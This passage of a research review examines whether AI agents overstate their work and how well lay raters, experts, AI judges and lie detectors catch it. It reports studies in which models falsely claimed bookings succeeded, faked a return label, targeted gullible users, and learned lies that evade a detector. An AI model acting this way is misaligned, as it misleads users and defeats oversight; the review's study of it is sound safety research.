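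The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. The researchers had to revise the documents repeatedly before models applied the new beliefs reliably, so finding no effect in another model would be hard to interpret.

Even a larger gap in these tests would not show that models tune their overstatement to what a grader will accept. The documents changed the grader's preferences but not its ability to catch false claims. A grader that prefers completion might read every log or none, and a model that tunes its claims should treat those graders differently. The tests also recorded only whether the model broke a promise, which gives no amount of overstatement to compare with a threshold. The same method could test for tuning if one copy of the model learned from the documents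 that graders accept claims of up to 70 files without opening the log, and another learned that they accept up to 90. The researchers would then measure how many files each copy claimed to have read.

### A booking assistant learned to hide errors

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

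In one setting, an assistant tries to book a ticket and gets an error message that the user can't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, and over several rounds of training it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. This is an actual overclaim, and the model hardly ever made such claims before training. The result is therefore more direct evidence that approval training can cause overclaiming than the reading or shopping experiments, although the approval came from another language model playing the user.

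The researchers also tried having a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings, but it learned a less obvious way to avoid admitting the error. It talked users out of booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

A separate experiment varied the users. People told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Some rewarded encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Background details hinted at which kind of user was speaking, such as whether they were easily convinced or independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give harmful encouragement to them and suitable advice to almost everyone else. The model also targeted users this way when the researchers used cues other than words like "gullible".

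A single model can learn to treat evaluators differently if it can tell them apart. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the change in the model trained with 2% susceptible users, presumably because few of the test questions contained the cues the model used to recognize those users. A safety test that uses only one kind of reader could miss overstatement that a model adjusts to its reader for the same reason.

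The two findings come from different settings, though. The booking assistant learned to make false claims about its work, but all its users had the same blind spot. The therapist learned to distinguish between users when giving harmful advice, not when describing its own work. Williams and colleagues did not train a booking assistant with some users who look for a confirmation email and others who don't. That would have tested whether false claims of success go mainly to the users who never look.

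They also point out that in ordinary RLHF, a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer. A model can adapt to individuals more easily when the people who chat with it also rate its answers, so training on ordinary users' feedback carries more risk that the model will fit its claims to each reader.

### Models did not exploit inexperienced users more

Expertise should lower a reader's plausibility threshold. Two later studies varied what users said about themselves, without any additional training.

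In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and compared their responses to customers who mentioned a vulnerability with their responses to matched customers who said the opposite. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts without the sales goal, but with the goal it used the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

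Across the nine open-weight models, the goal increased this kind of exploitation by 10.4 points more for customers with money trouble than for their matched controls, and by 6.7 points more for customers in distress. The effect was 3.4 points smaller for customers who said they did not understand the subject than for those who claimed to know it well.

This is some evidence against the idea that models already take advantage of ignorance, but the measure included only replies that used the customer's stated situation as a reason or as pressure. It would have missed a model that made a bolder false claim to a novice without mentioning their inexperience.

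*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) examined how six models advised users on stopping smoking. The models mentioned fewer basic facts to users who described themselves as experts than to novices. If models left out what readers wouldn't notice was missing, we'd expect them to leave out more for novices. However, the expert users also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, and a pharmacist may not need the basics. Leaving out well-known facts about nicotine is also quite different from hiding that 40 files went unread.

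### Pressure increases false reports

Two benchmarks from October 2026 compare agents under pressure with agents doing the same task in neutral conditions. In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 1,532 pairs of tasks. The pressured version of each task adds a threat, a reward, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. These are the average rates of deception across nine models:

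| Type of task | Neutral version | Pressured version |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the result | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long tasks whose facts change along the way | 31.3% | 87.0% |

Good behaviour in neutral conditions did not guarantee good behaviour under pressure. On the long tasks, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3.1% to 99.6%.

The "opportunity" tasks seem closest to the ideal test, because they concern gaps in what the recipient can check. In a worked example, an agent has to download an aircraft inspection record, but the file does not exist. Both versions of the prompt include a statement that the recipient can't see the agent's files or logs. The pressured version also includes the sentence "Users can't review the files; just return the download location." Because the recipient's access is the same in both versions, a difference in the agent's reports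 can't be due to access. The added sentence is also an instruction to return a download location when there is no download, so an agent that invents one may be following the instruction rather than taking advantage of what the recipient can't check. In another published example, the pressured prompt includes an instruction to mark a security task as completed.

More pressure did not always produce more deception. In tool tasks, Claude Opus 5's deception rate was 58.7% with a reward alone but 19.3% when the researchers combined all four kinds of pressure, while its refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The heavy-handed prompts seem to have made the model suspicious. Similarly, an experiment that announces an audit too conspicuously could end up measuring the model's caution about the prompt instead of whether it tunes its claims to the evaluator.

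A Claude model also judged all the runs, including those by Claude models. Its verdicts matched the combined judgment of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated everyday apps for email, shopping and payments. Pressure came from a message, a damaged file, a limit on searches or some other part of the task. An AI judge then compared each agent's reports with what the agent had seen and done. Deception rates in the 477 pressured tasks were much lower than in DecepEval, ranging from 0 of 472 judged runs for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search allowance and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the emails the user wanted gone.

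Each pressured task has a neutral version, but the main results give deception rates only for the pressured ones, so we can't tell from them how much of the deception the pressure caused. To test whether timing matters, the researchers took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had misled the user after receiving an official-looking notice at the start, and delayed the notice by two turns. The model then misled the user in only 12 of the 23 runs that the judge could decide. Part of that drop probably comes from selecting tasks where the model had already misled the user, since a model that deceives once will not always do so again.

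Neither benchmark varies what the evaluator can check while holding everything else fixed. They mostly change how much an agent gains by reporting success, which can make false claims of any size more attractive without changing which size is best for the agent. AgentDecept includes a case that shows how a limited evaluator could reward deception during training. A user asked for a return label to be forwarded to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent admitted this. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent a printable label. The agent that faked the label got a higher automatic score for completing the task.

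## Which overstated claims get past lay raters, experts and AI judges?

Lay raters miss most factual errors when a model states them confidently. Experts catch more, but in several experiments they still missed about half. AI judges are good at catching obvious errors in short answers, but they struggle to tell whether an agent finished a task or only said it did.

How much a model can gain by overstating its work depends on which overstatements evaluators miss. But few studies ask people to judge an agent's report of its own work. Most ask them to judge factual answers, medical advice or summaries, so the results are only a rough guide to how people would treat an agent's claim that it read 100 files.

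### Confident wording hid errors from crowd workers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to spot. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to be either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers on the research website Prolific then marked errors in each response. The researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

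| Instruction to the model | Responses crowd workers marked as factually wrong | Responses the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which contained the most. If every response they marked as faulty was faulty, they caught 57% of the faulty responses in the cautious group, 21% in the ordinary group and 9% in the assertive group.

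The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style and acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong.

Crowd workers could have caught many of these errors, because they were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for checking two responses for seven kinds of error. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that works out to less than three minutes per pair.

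Crowd workers also seem to have judged accuracy partly by their overall impression of a response. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that the model had written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, although the facts in them were no worse.

A separate group gave the responses an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered this score the most, while a factual error lowered it much less. Refusing a task differs from admitting that part of it is unfinished, but if raters treat the two similarly, admitting a failure would lower a model's score more than making a false statement.

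Assertive responses also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues suggest that RLHF may therefore make models more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in more than their training.

### Newer studies find the same weakness

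The models in that experiment are long obsolete, but *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people still relied too heavily on strongly worded answers in every language tested. GPT-4o used strong expressions of confidence in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones, so it may mislead readers more in some languages than in others.

A stated confidence level has a similar effect. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people answered questions and could change their answers after seeing a model's. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 6.0 percentage points and their confidence by 11.0. When they also saw how confident the model was, their accuracy rose by 7.5 points and their confidence by 16.0. Showing the model's confidence therefore added more to people's confidence than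 to their accuracy.

Professionals who express doubt may do worse in such comparisons. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) found that lay people who did not know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers' advice. The paper notes that lawyers often hedge and present both sides of an argument, but hedging may not explain the preference, because the model's advice also used more complex language. The experiments did not test whether people could spot wrong advice.

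Some raters barely read what they are judging. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowd workers, who were screened in advance and offered a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24% passed, although the check was meant to be simple and visible and two AI models passed it. The paper concludes that crowd workers are unsuitable for subjective judgments of long texts. In Hosking and colleagues' attention check, by contrast, raters scored more than 97% of the misplaced responses lower than the response beside them. Text length may explain part of the difference, and reports on long agent tasks are likely to come with a lot to read.

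### Suspicion alone did not lower approval

An evaluator may doubt a claim and still approve it. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people reviewed text from a language model and either accepted each paragraph or asked for changes. They accepted 24% of flawed paragraphs when they noticed the flaw and 92% when they did not. When they only suspected that something was wrong, they still accepted 90%.

A model trained on these decisions would hardly be penalised for making its readers uneasy, as long as they could not identify the problem. Such readers resemble the sceptics in Kartik and colleagues' model, who privately discount a claim without penalising it.

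In one version of the experiment, the model first asked the user clarifying questions. Participants then reported 23% of flaws that were closely related to a question, compared with 37% of other flaws. They may have assumed that the model would handle a subject properly once it had asked about it. If the same is true of work reports, an agent that asked whether to include the payment code in an audit and then skipped that code might face less scrutiny for the omission.

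### Experts penalised large errors much more than small ones

In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), crowd workers, better-educated raters and AI judges compared the same set of answers. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, while others had deliberate factual errors, language errors or less detail. The researchers edited the answers where GPT-4 had not followed its instructions.

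The "experts" were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and the questions were chosen to require no specialist knowledge. The comparison therefore reflects education and care more than knowledge of a field. The experts took about two minutes per pair of answers.

Wu and Aji converted the judgments into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a direct comparison, with a tie counting as half a win. Applied to their ratings for answers of about 100 words, the formula gives these results for the correct version:

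| Correct answer compared with a version containing | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| Several minor errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| Several major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |

Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, so they are the errors most like an inflated file count. A single minor error made almost no difference to how either group of people judged an answer. Crowd workers only slightly preferred correct answers to ones with major errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

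Crowd workers even rated long answers with several major errors above short, correct ones, and asking them to judge accuracy separately barely helped. Experts did better on both counts, but they judged only 200 pairs, so small differences in their column could be due to chance.

Crowd workers and experts agreed about individual pairs only slightly more often than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A reward model trained on one group's choices could therefore learn quite different preferences from one trained on the other's.

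In a more recent study, experts caught larger errors more often. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to review an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had replaced some of the ratings with wrong ones. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were wrong by two points, 41% of those wrong by three and 55% of those wrong by four. Overall, they caught 44% of the wrong ratings and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ones.

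We can put these rates into a simplified version of the audit model, in which an exaggeration earns its full size in points if the expert misses it and loses one point if the expert catches it. On average, a two-point exaggeration would earn 1.13 points, a three-point one 1.36 and a four-point one 1.25, so the three-point exaggeration would earn the most. These experts had no sharp plausibility threshold, but they grew more suspicious as errors got larger, which would still discourage the largest exaggerations. The planted errors were not claims about work, so the calculation illustrates the incentive but does not estimate it for real agents.

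### Doctors caught more errors but often disagreed

The most direct evidence about how knowledge of a field affects raters' judgments comes from medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked four physicians to rate GPT-3's answers to patients' questions for accuracy, then showed some of the answers to lay people. The lay participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of real doctors' answers.

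The lay participants did not necessarily miss 87% of clear errors, because an answer counted as low-accuracy even if most of the physicians were only unsure about it. The physicians also knew which answers came from an AI model. Six other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the model and the doctors. Physicians who knew the source rated the model much lower, so their low ratings may partly reflect distrust of AI rather than errors they detected.

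Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, avoided this problem by hiding the source of each answer. Three physicians reviewed the same 70 ChatGPT answers to hospital staff's questions about medicines, with each answer shown next to one from a physician.

| Evaluator's experience | ChatGPT answers in which the evaluator found an error |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 45.7% |
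| 4 years | 32.9% |
| 23 years | 55.7% |

The specialist with 23 years of experience reported the most errors, but the physician with four years reported fewer than the physician with one. Each experience level had only one person, so individual differences could explain the whole pattern. If all 39 answers the specialist flagged did contain an error, the physician with four years' experience caught at most 23 of them, or 59%.

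Agreement among the three physicians was also low. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.486, below the study's minimum of 0.667 for moderate reliability. A model trained on such ratings would get different rewards for the same answer depending on which physician judged it. The answers came from GPT-3.5, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models.

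Experts can also defer to a wrong AI suggestion even when they can see the evidence themselves. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after being shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

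| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists could see the images, so access to the evidence doesn't explain the differences between groups. Greater experience helped, but even the best group got most of these cases wrong. The early run of correct suggestions may have contributed to these errors. Evaluators could likewise come to trust an agent that reports its work accurately for months, and then accept a later false claim.

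### Knowledge, time and access solve different problems

Studies of experts often mix up three advantages that need to be separated: knowledge of the field, time to check and access to the evidence. In the audit, a senior programmer who reads only the brief can't tell whether the agent opened 60 files or 100, though knowledge of the field can lower the highest number they would believe. An office assistant with the log could count the files in a few minutes.

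Other claims need a different combination:

| Statement in the brief | What an evaluator needs to find out that it is false |
|---|---|
| "I reviewed all 100 files" | The log and a few minutes |
| "This flaw exposes customers' card numbers" | The code, knowledge of security and perhaps an hour |
| "There are no other serious flaws" | The code, knowledge of security and possibly days |
| No mention that the tests never ran | The log and an idea of what the agent should have done |

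Knowledge matters most for the second and third claims. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists reviewed AI answers about scientific papers. They found that the model sometimes confused technical concepts or misunderstood basic principles, and several worried that plausible-sounding statements would mislead non-experts. In the first phase, a developer and a group of experts identified 49 types of error. Both found 20 of these, the developer alone found 14 and the experts alone found 15, so subject experts could not have fully replaced someone who knew how the system worked.

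The effect of time is less clear, because none of these experiments varied it alone. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify, and that junior and non-specialist clinicians agree with wrong outputs more often. Explaining the system's decision to evaluators does not reliably help and can increase their trust in a wrong decision. An agent's account of its own work may have a similar effect if evaluators treat a detailed explanation as evidence.

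Even knowledgeable reviewers can miss omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because reviewers have to notice what is missing. If this also holds for AI models' reports on their work, stricter reading could discourage false statements but do little to discourage omissions.

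Access to the evidence isn't enough either. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the evidence and relevant experience but not enough time to examine all of it, and retrained models still misled them.

### AI judges miss subtle errors

In Wu and Aji's comparison, GPT-4 was more reliable than the human experts at telling correct answers from those with major errors. GPT-4 had written the answers itself, which could have helped it, but Claude-1 also did slightly better than the experts on major errors. But both models sometimes preferred a long answer with errors to a short, correct one, and GPT-4 occasionally did so even after pointing out the errors.

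AI judges have done worse on errors that take specialist knowledge to spot. *ReFACT* (2025) tested whether models could recognise false scientific statements that sounded plausible. When GPT-4o compared a true version of a statement with a false one, it was right 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

Newer models can find errors that experts miss. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how cancer research papers presented their results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of the four, and the other models found none. But GPT-5 found three errors that the human missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found two.

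In the same study, the AI models tended to give similar answers when asked for the papers' limitations, whereas human experts gave different ones that complemented each other. Adding a second AI judge may therefore catch fewer new problems than adding a second expert. If several judges miss the same kind of problem, a model trained on their combined score can still exploit that.

AI judges may also share lay people's preferences. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that an AI judge agreed with lay users on 80% of comparisons in both dietetics and mental health, more often than it agreed with subject experts. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts and lowered its agreement with lay users to 76%. High agreement with lay users is therefore weak evidence that an AI judge would catch what an expert would.

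### Judges rarely recognised false success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested AI judges on actual claims of completed work. The main data came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. Advani uses the term "false success" for cases such as an agent telling a customer that it has issued a refund when the database shows no refund.

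The data covered 9,876 conversations with agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures (35.6%) they claimed success in their final message. Advani identified these claims by searching for typical phrases, and human labels matched the search results in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

Five AI judges then tried to distinguish false successes from real ones. Each judge's answers gave every conversation a score for how likely it was that the agent had failed. Advani measured the judges' performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

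A developer who uses these scores has to choose a cutoff above which to reject a report. Lowering the cutoff raises the detection rate but also rejects more honest reports. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the rate of false alarms for every cutoff, so it measures how well the judge separates the two groups, wherever the developer sets the cutoff.

| Judge | Full conversation | Final message removed | All the agent's words removed |
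|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

No judge exceeded 0.65 under any instructions, including those that asked for step-by-step reasoning or provided a checklist. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, which the agents had not seen, and the best of them reached 0.632.

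A simple word-frequency classifier did much better. It gave more weight to words and two-word phrases that were common in one conversation but rare in the others, then learned from labelled examples which ones predicted false success. On tasks outside its training data, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83.

### Judges rewarded a confident ending

Advani found that the judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion. Advani tested this by comparing false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it could not do the task or handed the customer to a human. The agent had failed in both cases, so a perfect judge would give both similarly high failure scores, and its AUROC for telling them apart would be about 0.5.

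The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, meaning that in at least 70% of pairs they considered the honest agent more likely to have failed than the agent that falsely claimed success. For three judges that Advani examined more closely, failure scores differed on average by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a developer used such a judge as a reward, an agent that could not finish a task would usually get a higher reward by claiming success.

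Confident language is only part of the explanation, though. Removing the final message helped four of the five judges, but never by more than 0.08, and judges that saw none of the agent's words still did little better than chance. They seem to have had trouble telling from the rest of the record whether the agent had done what the customer needed. Greenblatt's AI reviewers were similarly swayed by persuasive write-ups.

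The study's second benchmark, AppWorld, is weaker evidence. Agents attempted tasks in simulated personal apps and recorded whether they had succeeded. They marked 75.8% of the 1,879 failures with such a record as successes. Advani reports that no judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.95 for the classifier. But every conversation in this comparison was a failure, and the judges had to say whether the task was complete. A judge that correctly called every task incomplete would score about 0.5, so the result does not show that the judges failed to notice incomplete work.

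The classifier's practical advantage is also smaller than it looks. Advani reports that if a company reviewed the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier would catch 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. But the reported precision figures imply that about 7% of the conversations in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. With that many false successes, even a perfect judge could catch at most about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the conversations. AUROC does not depend on this mix, so the comparison between 0.64 and 0.83 is more reliable.

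The classifier also benefited from training on examples from the same field. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.70, depending on the type of classifier. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style also changed its classification in roughly 20 to 25% of cases. A model trained against such a classifier might learn to avoid the phrases it flags without becoming more honest.

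The AI judges are older models, and newer ones may be better at catching overstated claims. But many developers used models of this generation as judges, so the judges' preferences may have shaped the agents in use today.

False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check what had changed. This is consistent with agents claiming less when a false claim would soon be discovered. But Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because customers could check the result in only one domain, and telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways.

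### Researchers have not tested whether expert ratings reduce overclaiming

Several studies have measured how well experts detect errors, but apparently none has compared how much models overclaim when trained on expert versus lay ratings. We therefore don't know how much of the experts' advantage would remain once models are trained on their ratings.

Using expert raters would probably help somewhat. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing reward models often judge outputs better than non-expert raters do, so only the highest-quality human ratings can still improve them. Training also seems to pass on a judge's particular blind spots, as *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* found with AI judges, so a model trained on ratings from experts with fewer blind spots should have fewer to exploit.

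The audit model gives a rough idea of how much detection would matter. For an agent that can either report its work truthfully or claim to have finished everything, the table shows how much of the work it would have to do before truthful reporting became the better choice. The detection rates come from Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers and the experts in *EduPanel*. The two groups judged different kinds of errors, so the rows illustrate the incentive and don't compare the groups.

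| Detection rate | If a caught claim earns 0 | If a caught claim earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (crowd workers, assertive answers) | 91% | 82% |
| 21% (crowd workers, ordinary answers) | 79% | 58% |
| 44% (experts) | 56% | 12% |

An agent that has done half the work is better off lying, even to an expert who catches 44% of false claims, unless it is penalized when caught.

The benefit could also shrink when a reward model replaces the experts. Suppose 100 briefs claim a full review and 60 of those claims are false. Experts with access to the log reject those 60 briefs and approve the other 40. A reward model trained only on the briefs and the experts' decisions cannot learn which claims were false, so it learns that experts approve 40% of briefs that claim a full review. If experts approve 70% of briefs that admit a gap, the reward model will give higher scores to briefs that admit one.

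This would discourage false claims, but it would also penalise agents that had read every file, and could teach them to report a gap that did not exist. The reward model would need the log as an input too in order to pass on the experts' full advantage.

Rubrics written by experts have a similar problem. An expert might add a criterion requiring the brief to state how many files the agent did not open. That would reward disclosure and help even a judge with little knowledge of security spot omissions. But a judge who couldn't see the log would also give credit to a brief that falsely said "none". A rubric can also leave out things that matter, as happened in the medical training described in *Checking the Checkers*.

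Existing comparisons provide little evidence on this question. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a model trained with criteria written for each prompt to the original model. A majority of AI judges preferred the trained model's answer in 63.3% of comparisons and the original's in 13.3%. For human raters, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%, with more ties. The human raters were not experts, and they judged which answer was better overall, so the result does not show whether the trained model made more false claims.

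A direct test would be to train four copies of one model on the same file reviews. Lay people would rate the reports from two copies and security experts would rate those from the other two, with equal time per report. In each pair, the raters and reward model for one copy would get only the report, while those for the other would also get the log. Researchers would then compare all four copies' reports on new tasks with the record of the work. If the copy trained by lay people with the log overclaimed less than the one trained by experts without it, developers would do better to give their existing raters the log than to hire experts.

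## Do adversarial checks reduce overstatement or move it elsewhere?

Searching a report for faults should catch more false claims than reading it for an overall impression, but a model trained against the search may learn which false claims it misses. In the closest controlled test, Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), small models ended up either mostly honest or lying in more than 85% of their answers, depending on the training method and how many lies the detector caught.

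### A weak lie detector taught models to evade it

Cundy and Gleave used AI models to write 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an assistant's notes describe a serious setback on a project, and a manager preparing for a board meeting asks how the project is going. The deceptive answer reports groundbreaking progress. An answer counted as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicted it.

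The researchers designed the labels to simulate a company with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer the deceptive answer unless something alerts them to the lie. Careful labellers recognise lies but cost more, so they see only the answers that a lie detector flags. The detector is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as it processes an answer. The researchers trained it on 5% of the data.

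An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a caught lie −1. Under the standard preference formula, the simulated labellers therefore chose an undetected lie over the truth in 73% of pairs and a caught lie over the truth in 12%. Telling lies that the detector missed was still the highest-scoring behaviour, so an incentive to lie remained.

The researchers then trained models on these labels in two ways. In on-policy training, which works like the last step of RLHF, the model writes eight answers to each question and can learn to repeat a lie that the reward model scores highly. In off-policy training, the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs instead of its own answers. The table gives results for three of the trained models.

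| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

Across all runs, on-policy training produced deception rates above 85% when the detection rate was below roughly 70 to 75%, and deception fell sharply above that range. With off-policy training, the deception rate stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates and rose only gradually as the detector got weaker. The original model already lied in about 22% of its answers, so off-policy training made it somewhat more honest at best.

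### The switch came at twice the break-even rate

The payoffs imply a break-even point, which Cundy and Gleave do not calculate. If the detector caught lies at random with probability p, a lie would earn on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

A truthful answer always gets a reward of 1, so lying would get a higher reward on average only if the detector caught fewer than one lie in three. A similar calculation, based on the labellers' choices between pairs instead of the rewards, gives a break-even detection rate of 38%.

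The models switched to lying at about twice that rate. An appendix to the paper puts the switch nearer 60% for the ordinary reward model, still far above either figure. The models must therefore have favoured lies that the detector tended to miss. One model lied in 93% of its answers. Its detector had caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, and at that rate each lie would have earned only 0.29 points on average. But nearly all the model's answers scored below the detector's cutoff, because on-policy training had moved it towards lies unlike those in the dataset.

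Many of these evasive answers still received higher suspicion scores from the detector than truthful answers did. A stricter cutoff would have caught them but raised more false alarms. This is what we'd expect if training changes lies only enough to pass the check. The result is good evidence that a model can adapt the kind of false statement it makes to what an evaluator misses. It doesn't show how large overstatements are, because each answer counted only as truthful or deceptive.

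### Stronger detectors worked partly because training was imperfect

On-policy training produced honest models at high detection rates, even though a detector that catches 90% of lies still misses some that a model could exploit. One reason is that the reward model has to learn where the detector fails, and a better detector gives it fewer examples of those failures.

Cundy and Gleave tested this with a more capable reward model, which they trained on the true payoffs. As the detector's catch rate fell from 88% to 70% of lies, the share of missed lies that the reward model correctly identified as missed rose from about 35% to about 55%, and the trained model's deception rate rose from about 25% to about 90%. The researchers doubt that the reward model's improvement alone can explain such a large jump. But models trained with it needed a stronger detector before they became honest, so a detector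 that is good enough today could fail once reward models improve.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model during on-policy training also mattered. The researchers had first trained the starting model to imitate the answers that labellers chose, and it seldom lied. With a detection rate of about 68% and a weak penalty (β below 0.05), about 90% of the answers were undetected lies, but deception fell towards zero as the researchers raised β. With a detection rate of about 91%, β made much less difference.

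But companies may not be able to rely on a strong penalty. Cundy and Gleave note that developers are using lower and lower values of β to train reasoning models. The penalty also helps only if the starting model is honest, since it would keep a dishonest model from changing much too.

### Why a company might use a lie detector anyway

A company that skips the detector and has its careful labellers check answers at random may catch too few lies. Cundy and Gleave consider a case with 120,000 answers, of which one in ten is a lie. A detector trained on 300 examples catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the truthful answers. Training and using it takes about 18,000 careful reviews. Under the payoffs above, a lie then earns −0.4 points on average. If the labellers spent those 18,000 reviews on random answers, they would catch only 15% of the lies, and a lie would earn 1.55 points on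 average, more than a truthful answer earns.

That advantage lasts only as long as the detector keeps catching 80% of lies. Random checks are weaker at first, but they have no blind spot that a model could learn to exploit.

The experiment's simplifications could also affect these numbers. A formula with fixed payoffs stood in for the labellers, and the cheap ones were assumed to prefer undetected lies. All the examples came from one dataset, the detector was trained and used on the same kinds of question, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. The experiment did not measure how useful an answer was, so a model could not gain by doing better work.

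GPT-4o classified the trained models' answers without relying on the detector, so the results include lies that the detector missed. The fall in lying at high detection rates was therefore a real reduction in explicit false statements. But the deception rate would not show whether training had shifted some models from lies to omissions. For example, an assistant that answered the manager's question with a true remark about the project's budget would have contradicted nothing in its notes.

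### Critics help evaluators, but not always

Unlike a lie detector, which only flags possible lying, a critic (which can be another AI model) points to a specific fault that the evaluator can check.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained AI critics to find problems in code written by AI models. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critics' reviews to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", so training had rewarded some faulty work. But the critics also invented bugs, and people working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone while reporting fewer invented ones.

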